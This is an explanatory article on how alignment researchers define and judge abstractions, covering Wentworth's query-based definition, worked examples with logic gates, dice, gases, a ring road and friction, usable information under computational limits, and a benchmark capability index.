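# Abstraction in AI alignment research: how to simplify a complex system and judge the result

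## What abstraction means and why AI systems call for it

In AI alignment research, abstraction means replacing a detailed description of a system with a smaller one that still answers some questions about it correctly. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. They need smaller descriptions of almost everything they study, because a large neural network contains too many numbers for anyone to follow one by one, and the world it acts in is even larger.

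In a 2019 post, *What is Abstraction?*, the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth defined an abstract model as one that leaves out information contained in a concrete model of a system, but still lets someone who has only the abstract model predict certain things about the system reliably. The requirement for reliable prediction is the more important part of the definition, since anybody can throw information away. Erik, Leon and Lawrence point out in *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of Wentworth's research, that a person who discarded details at random would probably lose some crucial ones and keep many useless ones.

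### One computer, four descriptions

Erik and colleagues illustrate abstraction with a computer running a program. At a very low level, the computer is a vast number of electrons moving through chips. Nobody can work with that description, but an engineer can ignore nearly everything about the electrons, keep only the voltages at various points on the chip, and in most cases predict what the computer will do almost as well. The engineer can then ignore the exact voltages too and treat the chip as an idealised circuit of logic gates. The program is a still higher-level description, a few lines of text that a programmer can read without knowing that the gates exist.

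In each of these steps, the low-level model is the starting description, and the high-level model is the smaller description that stands in for it. These labels are relative, so voltages are high-level compared with electrons but low-level compared with gates. The abstraction map is the rule that turns each low-level state into a high-level state.

A single NAND gate illustrates how the abstraction map works. The gate has two input wires and one output wire, and its output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. The physical chip has only voltages, so the map labels anything near zero volts "0" and anything near the supply voltage "1". (In Wentworth's version of the example, 0.01 V and 0.02 V both count as zero.) If the supply is 1 V and the inputs are at 0.02 V and 0.97 V, the map turns the inputs into 0 and 1, and the NAND rule gives an output of 1. An engineer who instead calculated the output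 from the physics of every transistor might get 0.98 V, which the map also turns into 1. Because the two methods agree, the engineer can use the NAND rule instead of the physics.

The map runs in only one direction, because many different voltages become the same 0 and nobody can recover the original voltage from the 0 alone. The lost detail doesn't matter for predicting the output, but it would matter for predicting how hot the chip will run.

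The agreement is also imperfect. Noise in the wires occasionally produces a wrong output, which the gate description does not predict. Wentworth considers such imperfection normal for abstractions. In another 2019 post, *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, he treats the exact abstractions of pure mathematics and computer science as an unusual corner case "with zero fuzz". He thinks most of the interesting problems lie outside it.

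### Other things people call abstraction

In mathematics, to abstract often means to find what many instances share. Someone notices that 1+1=2\*1 and that 2+2=2\*2, and writes n+n=2\*n, which covers them all. The computer, by contrast, was one system described in several ways. Wentworth counts the algebra as abstraction in his sense too, because the general formula omits the value of n and keeps the theorem. But abstraction doesn't always require several instances. A circuit diagram of an odd hand-built machine is an abstraction of that machine even if no other machine resembles it.

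Programmers also use the word for building a unit out of parts. For example, a program may define a User as an email address plus a password. Programmers call User an abstraction even though the definition leaves nothing out. A procedure named setPassword is slightly different, because a programmer can use it without knowing the steps inside. It adds random characters to the password, scrambles the result with a hash function, and saves it.

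When a reader raised these programming cases, Wentworth replied that his early drafts had contained two operations: merging several variables into one and discarding information from a variable. He had since come to think that discarding information characterises abstraction, because most of the interesting properties come from it. Merging is usually a preparatory step. For example, an engineer who draws a box around four transistors and calls it a NAND gate still has as many voltages to track as before. The engineer has less to track only after ignoring the voltages inside the box and rounding off those at its edge.

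One commenter on *What is Abstraction?* objected to Wentworth's definition, wanting to keep the word for the mathematician's sense: a model that works across many unrelated domains, as addition works for numbers, strings and sheep. The commenter complained that Wentworth had described "basic modeling" instead.

Abstraction in this sense is more or less ordinary modelling. Stuart and Kozlov (2024), in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*, quote the philosopher Demetris Portides, who finds idealisation and abstraction in most if not all kinds of scientific representation, so a definition that excluded ordinary models would be strange. A stronger objection is that the definition is too broad. If a smaller description qualifies whenever it predicts something, then practically every smaller description qualifies until somebody states which questions it has to answer. Wentworth concedes this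 in the post.

Another commenter asked whether an abstraction must also make the answers easier to work out. Suppose someone discards the irrelevant information, encrypts the rest, and supplies the key only as the solution to a very hard mathematical problem. The result still technically meets the definition of an abstraction. Wentworth replied that he had in effect assumed infinite computing power, and that he expected a version of probability theory for reasoners with limited computing power to exclude such scrambled descriptions. This gap matters to anyone who wants to understand a neural network, because information in the network that no one can decode is about as useful as an encrypted file without the key.

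### Probability, bits, weights and activations

Researchers usually state all this in the language of probability. The conditional probability $P(A \mid B)$ is the probability of A for someone who has learned B:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}$$

If a NAND gate's four input combinations are equally likely, its output is 1 with probability 3/4. Learning that the first input is 0 raises the probability to 1, while learning that the input is 1 lowers the probability to 1/2.

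The gate description is a good abstraction because a person who knows the exact input voltages and a person who knows only the zeros and ones give almost the same probability to each output:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{exact voltages}) \approx P(\text{output} \mid \text{zeros and ones})$$

Here "output" means a 0 or a 1. If the question were about the output voltage to three decimal places, the two people would no longer agree.

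A bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of $2^k$ equally likely possibilities takes $k$ bits. If a meter distinguishes 1,024 equally likely voltages, a reading carries 10 bits, because $2^{10} = 1024$. Mapping the lower half of the range to 0 and the upper half to 1 keeps one bit and discards nine.

A neural network is a long calculation made of very simple steps. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers that the network computes on the way from one particular input to an output, so they change with every input. A single unit might take two inputs, multiply each by −1, add 2, and replace any negative result with zero. (Strictly speaking the 2 is a "bias", but people often count it loosely among the weights.) The unit's activations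 come out as follows:

| First input | Second input | Activation | Activation after mapping positive to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is a NAND gate. A researcher who reads the unit this way ignores the difference between an activation of 2 and one of 1. This does no harm unless something later in the network depends on that difference. In that case, the researcher's account of the unit is wrong, and the table doesn't show the error.

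### Why alignment researchers care

An AI system that acts in the world is part of the world, and therefore smaller than it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the consequence with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind. Emmy plays real life, and because she is inside the world she wants to model, she has no room for an accurate, detailed model of it. Textbook Bayesian reasoning starts with many complete hypotheses about the environment and rules out those that observations contradict, but Emmy cannot store even one. She has to think in terms of whole objects such as tables and chairs. A commenter on Wentworth's post made the same point about earwax, saying that someone could write a 50,000-page book about it and still leave out details critical for some purpose.

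The argument from size has exceptions. Wentworth notes that a territory with enough symmetry could have a perfect compressed map, though he doubts this applies to most real systems, such as the atoms in a city's streets. Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent smaller than the world could still know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions. That agent would have the right model but be unable to work out most of what follows from it, so in practice it would need shortcuts as badly as Emmy does.

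In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) make the size limit precise by treating an agent as a small machine running inside a much larger computation. They illustrate such an environment with Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which simple local rules determine each cell's next colour. They prove that such an agent's environment has infinitely many possible states and that the agent observes only part of it. More capacity helps the agent but never removes the constraint. They study continual learning, so they do not ask which summaries such an agent should keep.

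*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) gives a reason to think that a capable agent needs a model of the world. It builds on an earlier proof that, if an agent can pursue a wide enough range of long-horizon goals, an observer can compute an approximate model of its environment from the actions it takes to reach different goals. The model's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ or faster, where n is the depth of the goals, or roughly how much planning they require. The earlier proof covered only agents that never act at random, in a finite world that they observe completely. The 2026 paper extends the result to randomised agents, although the model that an observer can compute from them is worse. Together with the limit on size, these results make it likely that a capable AI system has some compressed picture of its surroundings,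 but they do not establish which details the picture omits.

People's aims are high-level too. Erik and colleagues observe that a full physical configuration of the universe is much too complicated to fit in a human brain, and that people usually care about things like their families or their status. Wentworth similarly told Daniel Filan in the podcast episode AXRP *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) that he cares about his trousers, windows and trees, and not so much about fluctuations in quantum fields. The water bottle on his table contained roughly a mole of particles, around $6 \times 10^{23}$, but six numbers were enough to give its position, plus a few more for the lid.

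Wentworth concludes from this that, with a good account of abstraction, a system learning what people value would only need to consider preferences over the sorts of object that people think about, rather than every possible preference over quantum fields. The same applies to measuring an AI system's "impact", where a broken window should count and a rearrangement of air molecules should not. Such an account would greatly narrow the search for what people value but not complete it, because a system can have the concept of a window without having learned whether anyone wants the window open.

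Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything humans value exists only in high-level models. They see this as an advantage because people can keep their values when their understanding of physics changes. For example, people did not have to stop loving their children when quantum mechanics was developed. But sometimes a better model of the world does not contain the thing that someone valued, which researchers call an ontological crisis. An AI system that revised its model of the world could have this problem with the goals people had given it.

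In the AXRP interview, Wentworth said that "agent" is itself an abstraction, because there is no fundamental physical line between an agent and its surroundings. Filan raised a good objection, which was that this does not oblige anyone to study abstraction in general. "Agent" is also a word, he said, and nobody needs a philosophy of language to study agents. Wentworth partly agreed, saying that physicists had defined force and pressure without a theory of abstraction and that the same approach might work for agency. He doubted that it would ever work for "water bottle" or "sunglasses", and he thought that even for agency the general theory would be faster, since direct attempts were making little progress. This is a judgment about research strategy, and researchers can reasonably reject it. Erik and colleagues, who are sympathetic, call their own version of the argument from human aims "only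 a vague motivation".

Neural networks give a more immediate reason for abstraction. A researcher can print out every weight in a network, and every activation on a given input, and still not know what the network is doing. Wentworth calls networks "giant tensors" (a tensor is an array of numbers), too big for a person to understand by looking at them.

Wentworth compares neural networks to the bacterium *E. coli*, which has about 4,400 genes. Bacteria in a dish will converge on a sugar cube because each one tracks whether the sugar around it is increasing. If it is, the bacterium keeps swimming, and if not, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists say that the cell gathers information and acts on it to get to the food, which helps them reason about the cell. But their models of the chemistry contain nothing labelled "information" or "goal", and Wentworth knows of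 no method for deriving those terms from the chemistry. People also describe neural networks as wanting or believing things, and the same step is missing there. He is confident that mathematics can supply it, because he thinks people can understand mathematically whatever they can understand intuitively. That seems too quick, since intuitions can be mistaken, as when people see intentions in thunderstorms.

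*Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023) compares modern deep learning models to the weather or a brain, because all of them have many small, densely connected variables that affect one another in complex, non-linear ways. To handle this complexity, the paper proposes a theory of when a high-level causal explanation fits the low-level one. A researcher who claims that part of a network is a NAND gate, or that the whole network is pursuing a goal, is proposing a high-level model and needs a way to check it against the weights and activations.

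## Stating the questions the abstraction must answer

A company can photograph every street in New York City and make a street map from the photographs. *The Missing Math of Map-Making* uses this case to ask how anyone can call the map accurate when it discards nearly all the information in the photographs. The map is accurate for certain questions, such as what the shortest walk from Times Square to Central Park is, but it can't answer others, such as where the potholes are.

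Nobody can call an abstraction good or bad until they have fixed its queries, meaning the questions about the system that the high-level model is supposed to answer. Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, gives the example of a frictionless plane, which is a false description of any real slope. It is still a good abstraction for predicting how fast an object will roll down, as long as friction barely changes the answer, but it is useless for predicting how much the slope will warm up.

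### The smallest model that is enough

In *What is Abstraction?*, Wentworth starts with a low-level model M and a set of queries Q. Each query is a statement that may be true or false, such as "the pressure is 12 torr", and M gives it a probability. The smallest high-level model that answers the queries as well as M does contains exactly these probabilities:

$$P[Q \mid M]$$

A query's probability keeps everything in the data that is relevant to the query. If someone works out from a huge data file that a query has probability 0.7 and then loses the file, she should still say 0.7, so she has lost nothing that mattered to the query. No smaller summary would be enough, because she must be able to get 0.7 from any summary that keeps everything relevant, so that summary contains at least as much information as the probability does. *How to Throw Away Information* adds that a full probability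 distribution over a variable is enough for any query about that variable.

In practice, people rarely write the probabilities out. Wentworth's low-level model of a gas consists of all the molecules, the forces between them, and a distribution over their starting arrangement. One query might be whether the gas has a certain pressure, volume and temperature. There are endless such combinations, but for an ideal gas near equilibrium, an observer can calculate the answers from the temperature, the number of particles and the volume of the container. Real high-level models also tend to contain extra information. For example, a paper street map includes the position of every atom in the paper.

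### Four dice

Suppose that someone rolls four dice and the low-level model is the full result, die by die. There are $6^4 = 1296$ equally likely results, so a complete record takes $\log_2 1296 \approx 10.3$ bits. The total can be anything from 4 to 24, which makes 21 values, so recording it takes at most $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ bits. (The average is lower, about 3.8 bits, because middling totals come up more often.)

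You can work out from the total whether it is above 15 and whether it is even, but not which die is highest. If the total is 5, one die shows a 2 and the others show 1s, but each die is equally likely to be the one showing the 2. Other totals may make a tie more or less likely, but no total makes one die more likely than another to be the highest.

| What someone records | Possible values | Bits, at most | Is the total above 15? | Is the total even? | Which die is highest? |
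|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four dice | 1,296 | 10.3 | settled | settled | settled |
| The total | 21 | 4.4 | settled | settled | not settled |
| "Above 15?" and "even?" | 4 | 2 | settled | settled | not settled |
| The highest die, or "tie" | 5 | 2.3 | not settled | not settled | settled |

The total contains more information than the first two queries require. The minimal model for those two alone is a pair of yes-or-no answers. The total is the minimal model only when the queries include every question about its exact value.

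In these cases, all the probabilities in $P[Q \mid M]$ are 0 or 1, because M contains the complete result. They can fall between 0 and 1 if the player is about to roll the fourth die again and the query is whether the new total will be above 15. The old value of the fourth die no longer matters. If the other three add up to 9 or less, the probability is 0, and if they add up to 15 or more, it is 1. Sums from 10 to 14 give 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6. The minimal model therefore groups all 1,296 results into seven values, one for each probability.

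Millidge also proposes a way to measure how badly an abstraction does on a query. The "leak" is the difference between the true answer and the answer one gets from the high-level model, assuming nothing beyond it. Suppose four dice show 5, 4, 3 and 2, and someone records only the total, 14. The leak for "is the total even?" is zero, because the total is enough to answer it. The first die is the sole highest in only 28 of the 146 ways to roll 14, so a person who knows only the total gives the true answer to "which die is highest?" a probability of about 0.19. The leak for that question is $\log_2(146/28) \approx 2.4$ bits.

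### Choosing the questions afterwards

Wentworth noticed a serious problem with his own construction. He imagines telling a friend, "I am going to play tennis". The low-level model is the full microscopic state of Wentworth and his surroundings, and the high-level model is that sentence. The sentence omits the time, place, racket and opponent, but it changes the probability that he will hit a fuzzy ball in the next hour, answer his phone, or spend the hour playing the computer game Civilization.

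He found it hard to say what the queries were, except that they were all the statements whose probability changes when the friend hears the sentence, and he calls this definition "cheating". If people may choose the queries by looking at what the high-level model is informative about, then anything is an abstraction of anything. The street map has the same fault if its queries are whatever someone can work out from it.

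In the dice example, we can easily cheat by choosing questions to suit the abstraction. Suppose we multiply the first die by the second, add the third, divide by 7, and record only the remainder. This is a silly thing to record, but we can use it to answer every question about that remainder perfectly.

Making people state their queries in advance would stop them from adjusting the queries to fit a result, but they could still choose worthless ones. Millidge points out that if a query has the same answer whatever the state of the system, every abstraction is perfect for it. A query for the complete state of the system allows no abstraction, and answering it for the dice would take all 10.3 bits.

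As a remedy, Wentworth proposes looking for large sets of queries that all need roughly the same information. He calls summaries of that information natural abstractions. For a gas, a few measurements made now are enough to predict any large-scale measurement made later. He regards this as a fact about the gas, because the low-level model determines which large sets of queries need so little information.

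This seems right but incomplete, because "large" can't just mean numerous. Anyone can write a hundred questions about the silly remainder, such as whether it is above 3 or whether it is odd. A useful definition needs a source of queries that is independent of the summary being tested. Wentworth later proposes taking them from parts of the world far from the system.

### Whether usefulness depends on goals

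A commenter on the 2019 post took a different approach to the choice of queries. He imagined that he and a friend both want as many DNA strings as possible to have a prime MD5 hash. (MD5 is a standard procedure that scrambles any text into a 128-bit number.) He calls such strings "ana". Whether a piece of DNA is ana is a factual matter, since anyone can sequence it and calculate the hash. But the concept is useless in a world where nobody cares about it and nobody has built a detector for it.

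The commenter concluded that the right way to discard information depends on what a person wants, and compared abstraction to music compression, which exploits the defects of human ears. He also gave a case in which "ana" would be useful to someone with ordinary goals. An investigator who knows only that a criminal's DNA is ana has a reason to test whether a suspect's DNA is too, but the concept becomes pointless once the investigator has the criminal's whole genome.

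Wentworth replied that this was technically true but less important than it seemed, because some information is useful for a far wider range of goals than other information. Writing DNA as a string of four letters helps with many goals, while the hashes of those strings help with very few.

One can object that this reply has the same weakness as counting queries, because people can invent as many goals about hashes as about letters. But biology supports Wentworth. Cells build proteins by reading the sequence of letters, so the letters affect disease, inheritance and much else that people and animals have reason to care about, while nothing in a cell calculates an MD5 hash. The commenter's own example of a detector fits this explanation. If someone wired an ana detector to the trigger of something important, everybody nearby would need the concept, whether or not they cared about prime numbers.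 So goals matter, but the number of goals a piece of information can serve depends largely on what it affects.

Wentworth also argued that the shortest complete description of a system does not depend on anyone's goals, and that people who want an incomplete description can often reuse the same compression methods. For example, Huffman coding shortens a text file by giving common characters shorter codes, and the codes usually still work well after someone has decided to drop part of the text. This argument is weaker because it explains how to store the remaining text in less space, but not how to decide which part to drop.

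The dependence on goals can be measured. The philosopher Luciano Floridi defines the relevance of information to an agent by how accurately it answers a query, given the probability that the agent will ask that query. Millidge likewise averages the leak over all queries, weighting each by its probability. For the roll of 5, 4, 3 and 2, recording the total has an average leak of 0.24 bits if a player asks about the highest die one time in ten and otherwise asks whether the total is even. If the player asks only about the highest die, the leak is ten times as large, at 2.4 bits.

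### Summaries that nobody can use

Wentworth answered the objection about encryption by saying that he had assumed infinite computing power, which is a significant concession. *Abstractions are not Natural* points out that abstractions are useful because computing power is limited, so a theory without that limit leaves out one of the main reasons to abstract.

Erik and colleagues sharpen the objection with a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to carry out and reversible in principle, but practically impossible to undo. By the usual measure, the scrambled data still contains all the information in the original. From this, the researchers conclude that a complete theory of abstraction has to consider how a summary represents its information as well as how much it contains.

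Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a measure that takes the user's limits into account. Let V be the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. The observer's surprise at an outcome is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the rule gave it, and $H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the average surprise when the observer predicts Y from X with the best rule in V. $H_V(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the same quantity when the observer doesn't see X. The usable information is the difference:

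$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

Suppose an observer sees the total of the four dice and has to predict whether it is even, but can only use a cutoff, with one probability for totals above it and another for totals below. The total contains the full answer, which is one bit, but even and odd totals alternate, so the best cutoff, between 13 and 14, yields only about 0.009 bits. If someone else first divides the total by 2 and passes on the remainder, the same observer can use the whole bit.

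In standard information theory, no calculation on X can increase its information about Y. Xu and colleagues drop this limit for usable information, because decrypting a message makes it more useful. Their measure equals the standard one when V contains every possible rule, which corresponds to Wentworth's assumption of infinite computing power.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) applies the measure to machine learning. A neural network's representations of a text can't contain more information about the correct label than the text itself, but they can contain more usable information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. This measure doesn't depend on a particular task, so it can be used to compare datasets but not to determine whether a summary answers a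 given query.

A natural fix for Wentworth's construction would be to require that the intended user can calculate the answers from the high-level model. The best abstraction would then depend on the user as well as the queries, because the later layers of a neural network may be able to use information that a researcher can't.

### Two questions about an AI system's mistakes

Suppose a developer gives an AI system 10,000 multiplication problems and it gets 300 wrong. The low-level model is a complete record of the test, including every activation. If the query is "how often does it make a mistake?", the developer can discard nearly all of the record and keep two numbers, 300 and 10,000. These give an error rate of 3%, with a margin of error of roughly a third of a percentage point for new problems of the same kind.

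One of the mistakes was answering 308 for 17 × 24, which is 408. The two summary numbers can't explain why that error occurred. Millidge distinguishes questions about the distribution of a system's parts from questions about one particular part. The distribution's parameters can answer only the first kind.

"Why" is also not a query in Wentworth's original sense, because it isn't a statement with a probability, so the developer has to turn it into statements that have one. The system may have added 68 and 340 column by column without carrying the 1. The query would then be "would it have answered 408 if it had carried the 1?" Wentworth accepts such what-if questions as queries, though he notes that they require some changes to his definitions. To answer this one, the developer needs a high-level model that includes the two partial products, the columns and the carried digit, all of which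 the error rate omits.

A second system might also get 300 problems wrong, but because it misreads 7 as 1. The two systems are identical for the query about frequency, so the minimal model can't distinguish them. The carrying explanation doesn't give the error rate either, unless the developer also knows how often the problems require carrying and how often the system fails to do it.

Even a question about frequency can require the larger model if the problems change. Suppose all 300 of the first system's mistakes came from 1,000 problems that involved a difficult carry, so it failed on 30% of those and none of the rest. If half the problems in the next batch involve a difficult carry, the developer should expect an error rate of 15%, but a developer who had kept only the two numbers would predict 3%.

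## Choosing between a summary and a selection of features

In 2020, a reader commented on a post where Wentworth had restated his account of abstraction, and distinguished a street map from a high-level model of a gas. The reader thought that the map was the city with some detail removed. Broadway, for example, is both a line on the map and a street in New York. The gas model, in the reader's view, threw out everything and put something new in its place, such as temperature, which no single molecule has. To show this, the reader wrote a low-level and a high-level model of the gas as computer code. The low-level model was a list of particles, each with a compound, speed, direction and mass, while the high-level model had only a pressure, volume and temperature.

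Wentworth first replied that the map is a summary too, since city streets are made of molecules and a line on paper summarises the positions of a vast number of them. But he agreed that the reader had noticed a difference, and after more comments he attributed it to how much structure survives. A street map blurs the city only up to a certain resolution, so streets that cross in the city still cross on paper, whereas the gas model blurs the gas "all the way" and leaves one object with no parts. He placed the Navier-Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, between the two. They average over molecules as the gas model does, but separately within small cells, so an engineer can still see that water moves faster in the middle of a pipe than at its wall.

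A summary is a new quantity, such as temperature, computed from many low-level parts. A selection of features is a model that keeps some parts of the system and the relations between them, and drops the rest. If Wentworth is right, the two differ only in degree, because every feature that is kept, such as a street on a map, is already a summary of smaller things. The distinction still matters in practice because the two kinds of model are useful for different questions.

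### Adding variables, then dropping the originals

The reader was also right that something gets added. According to Wentworth, one makes a high-level model by adding new variables to the low-level model, each computed from the old ones, and then discarding all the originals.

A simplified gas might have four identical molecules with speeds of 300, 400, 500 and 600 metres per second. The first step adds a fifth number, the average of the squared speeds, which is 215,000. The second step deletes the four speeds. Multiplying the remaining number by half a molecule's mass gives the average energy of motion, which determines the temperature of a real gas. A molecule with exactly that energy would move at about 464 metres per second, which is not the speed of any of the four molecules.

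In symbols, let $X_L$ be the low-level variables, $X_H$ the new ones, and $f$ the abstraction map, so that $X_H = f(X_L)$. The enlarged model contains both:

$$P[X_L, X_H] = P[X_L]\,P[X_H \mid X_L]$$

The last factor is always 0 or 1, because $f$ leaves nothing to chance. Dropping the originals means adding up the probabilities of all the low-level states that give the same $X_H$:

$$P[X_H] = \sum_{X_L} P[X_L, X_H]$$

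The street map comes from the same two steps, but its $f$ produces a separate variable for each street, whereas the $f$ for the gas combines all the molecules into a few numbers. If $f$ only copied the first molecule's speed, the result would be a pure selection, but a useless one, because that molecule would soon collide with others that the model had left out.

### A ring road described both ways

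Four towns, A, B, C and D, lie on a ring road. Driving from A to B takes 2 minutes, from B to C 3, from C to D 4, and from D back to A 5. The low-level model would include every car, traffic light and patch of asphalt. A planner could select the towns and the four driving times, which makes a small map, or summarise the whole road by the mean shortest driving time between two towns.

There are six pairs of towns. The planner can use the map to find the shortest trip for each pair, and can do it again for a day when the road between B and C is closed:

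| Trip | All roads open (minutes) | BC closed (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 2 |
| B to C | 3 | 11 |
| C to D | 4 | 4 |
| D to A | 5 | 5 |
| A to C | 5 | 9 |
| B to D | 7 | 7 |
| Mean | 4.33 | 6.33 |

The closure raises the mean from 4.33 to 6.33 minutes. A planner who had kept only the 4.33 could not have worked this out, because closing BC can have different effects on roads with the same mean. If the times for BC and DA were swapped, with 5 minutes for BC and 3 for DA, the mean would still be 4.33, but closing BC would raise it only to 5.00.

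A summary can cover closures if somebody thinks of them beforehand. Closing AB, BC, CD or DA on the first road gives means of 6.67, 6.33, 5.33 and 5.00 minutes. With the original 4.33, that makes five numbers, one more than the map's four driving times, and they still don't give the time from A to C. The mean also assumes that drivers make all six trips equally often. If half of all trips are between B and D and the other five pairs share the rest equally, the average trip takes 5.4 minutes, but the planner needs the map to calculate that.

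The map can also mislead the planner. It doesn't show traffic, so the figure of 6.33 is right only if drivers who used to take BC don't slow down the other roads. If they add a minute to each remaining leg, the mean rises to 8.00. A selection of features predicts the effects of a change well only if the relations it keeps still hold after the change.

For some purposes the mean is the better model. A delivery firm that makes every trip equally often can use it to budget 2,600 minutes for 600 trips. The mean also allows a comparison with a region that has nine towns and no ring road, where "close BC" would be meaningless.

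People can learn little about an underlying system from a summary that works well. Wentworth points out that in 1800 nobody knew that temperature and heat flow had anything to do with averages over molecules. He imagines a universe with different physics, in which heat is a fluid but behaves on a large scale much as it does in ours. An observer who measured only temperature might not be able to tell which universe it was, much as the planner can't tell which ring road the figure of 4.33 describes.

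### Hiding, ignoring and deleting

The same reader distinguished between hiding details, ignoring them and discarding them. A programmer who calls setPassword can't see the random characters or the hash function, because whoever wrote the procedure hid them. A programmer who counts the entries in a list of users could read every email address but ignores them. Someone who has only the temperature and volume of a gas can't look up a molecule's speed, because nobody kept it.

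Wentworth explained the first two cases, hiding and ignoring, by where one draws a boundary. Hiding puts the boundary around the thing described, so everything outside setPassword gets only its result. Ignoring puts it around whatever uses the information, so the counting routine takes in only the number of entries while the login page still reads email addresses. He treated deletion as hiding something and also losing the ability to look at it oneself. He found this odd to think about because he usually imagines an observer who can see everything.

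Colburn and Shute (2007), in *Abstraction in Computer Science*, associate neglecting information with mathematics and hiding it with computing. Mathematicians build structures for inference, so they can neglect whatever an inference doesn't need. Because computer scientists build patterns of interaction, they hide each part's details so that other parts don't depend on them. For example, if nothing outside setPassword depends on its steps, a programmer can replace the hash function without rewriting the rest of the program.

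In software, engineers have often designed and tested a component so that others can use it without looking inside. Neural networks have no such boundaries between their parts unless somebody builds them. A researcher who studies ten units and ignores the others has limited only what she looks at, and the ten units may still depend on everything she ignores.

Deleting details also prevents developers from examining them later. The developer who kept only two numbers from the multiplication test could not go back and ask about carrying. Keeping the full record but ignoring most of it would have given the same short description, and the developer could still have studied carrying later. Storage usually costs little compared with running a large test again, so developers have good reason to ignore details rather than delete them.

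### Leaving out a truth and stating a falsehood

Researchers can also simplify a system by deliberately distorting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes two kinds of idealisation. Aristotelian idealisation leaves out properties that don't matter to the problem, as when an astronomer records only a planet's position over time. Galilean idealisation distorts the system, as when a physicist treats an ice rink as frictionless. Many models do both. The usual model of the planets, for example, ignores most of their properties and treats them as perfect spheres.

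Some philosophers reserve the word "idealisation" for simplifications that distort. Stuart and Kozlov cite Martin Thomson-Jones's definition, under which idealisation "requires the assertion of a falsehood", while abstraction only leaves out a truth. On this view, the ring-road map is an abstraction if it just leaves out traffic, but it becomes an idealisation if someone adds that traffic never changes.

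The frictionless plane shows how easily one turns into the other. A block sliding down a slope at angle $\theta$ accelerates at

$$a = g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta)$$

where $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared and $\mu$ measures friction. With $\mu = 0.02$ and a slope of 30 degrees, the true acceleration is 4.73. A model without friction gives 4.90, which is less than 4% too high. On a slope of 2 degrees the true figure is 0.15 and the frictionless one is 0.34, more than double. At 1 degree a block placed on the slope would not move at all, but the frictionless model has it accelerating at 0.17.

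If the physicist assumed nothing about how much friction there is, she could conclude only that the acceleration on the steep slope is at most 4.90. To predict a specific acceleration, she has to give $\mu$ a value, and leaving the friction term out of the equation has the same effect as setting $\mu$ to zero. So although she describes her model as omitting friction, her calculation assumes there is none.

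Philosophers disagree about whether omission is harmless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones and Peter Godfrey-Smith hold that an abstraction contains nothing false, while Nancy Cartwright, Alan Musgrave and Uskali Mäki think it can be false, for example when it neglects something with a causal role. In a 2025 essay, Sanchez Dorado suspects that some scholars keep the distinction between abstraction and idealisation because it makes abstraction look like a harmless form of misrepresentation and idealisation look like the only problem. The sliding block example supports that suspicion. The distinction is clear enough when nobody calculates with the description, but people mostly want high-level models for making predictions.

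Millidge adds that the frictionless plane isn't a coarse-grained version of a real one. Averaging over the atoms of a real slope, however crudely, would still leave some friction. Coarse-graining is therefore only one kind of abstraction in his sense.

A physicist can often correct the false assumption by putting friction back. The philosopher Ronald Laymon proposed a condition for trusting such a model before that correction is made, which is that the real system's behaviour should get closer to the ideal behaviour as the system gets closer to the ideal. The block on the steep slope meets this condition, since halving the friction coefficient $\mu$ to 0.01 moves the acceleration from 4.73 to 4.82, nearer to the frictionless value of 4.90. Other systems do not, including some models of phase transitions such as boiling, where behaviour at the limit differs from behaviour anywhere near it.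 Robert Batterman and Collin Rice also describe distortions that nobody can remove without dismantling the whole model.

Portides distinguishes abstraction from idealisation without mentioning truth. For him, abstraction omits features, and idealisation modifies the features that remain. An engineer studying the NAND gate can shorten her physical description of a transistor by ignoring its weight, size and colour, but omitting features won't turn 0.97 volts into a 1. She needs the abstraction map for that. She chooses the map's cutoff between 0 and 1, but not arbitrarily, because the map works only if the device has two stable states. Similarly, a researcher who decides that a unit in a neural network stands for "carry the 1" whenever its activation is above 0.5 is choosing a label that she couldn't get by reading the activations more carefully.

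### A capability score as a summary

AI developers and outside researchers test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many of these scores into one number per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks that the index uses. Few models have scores on all of them, and old benchmarks stop being informative once every new model scores near 100%. The index handles both problems by working out how hard each benchmark is relative to the others, using the scores of models tested on several of them.

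The calculation resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability $C$, and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes on either side of that point. For example, WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI fits all these quantities together from benchmark results alone, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at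 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

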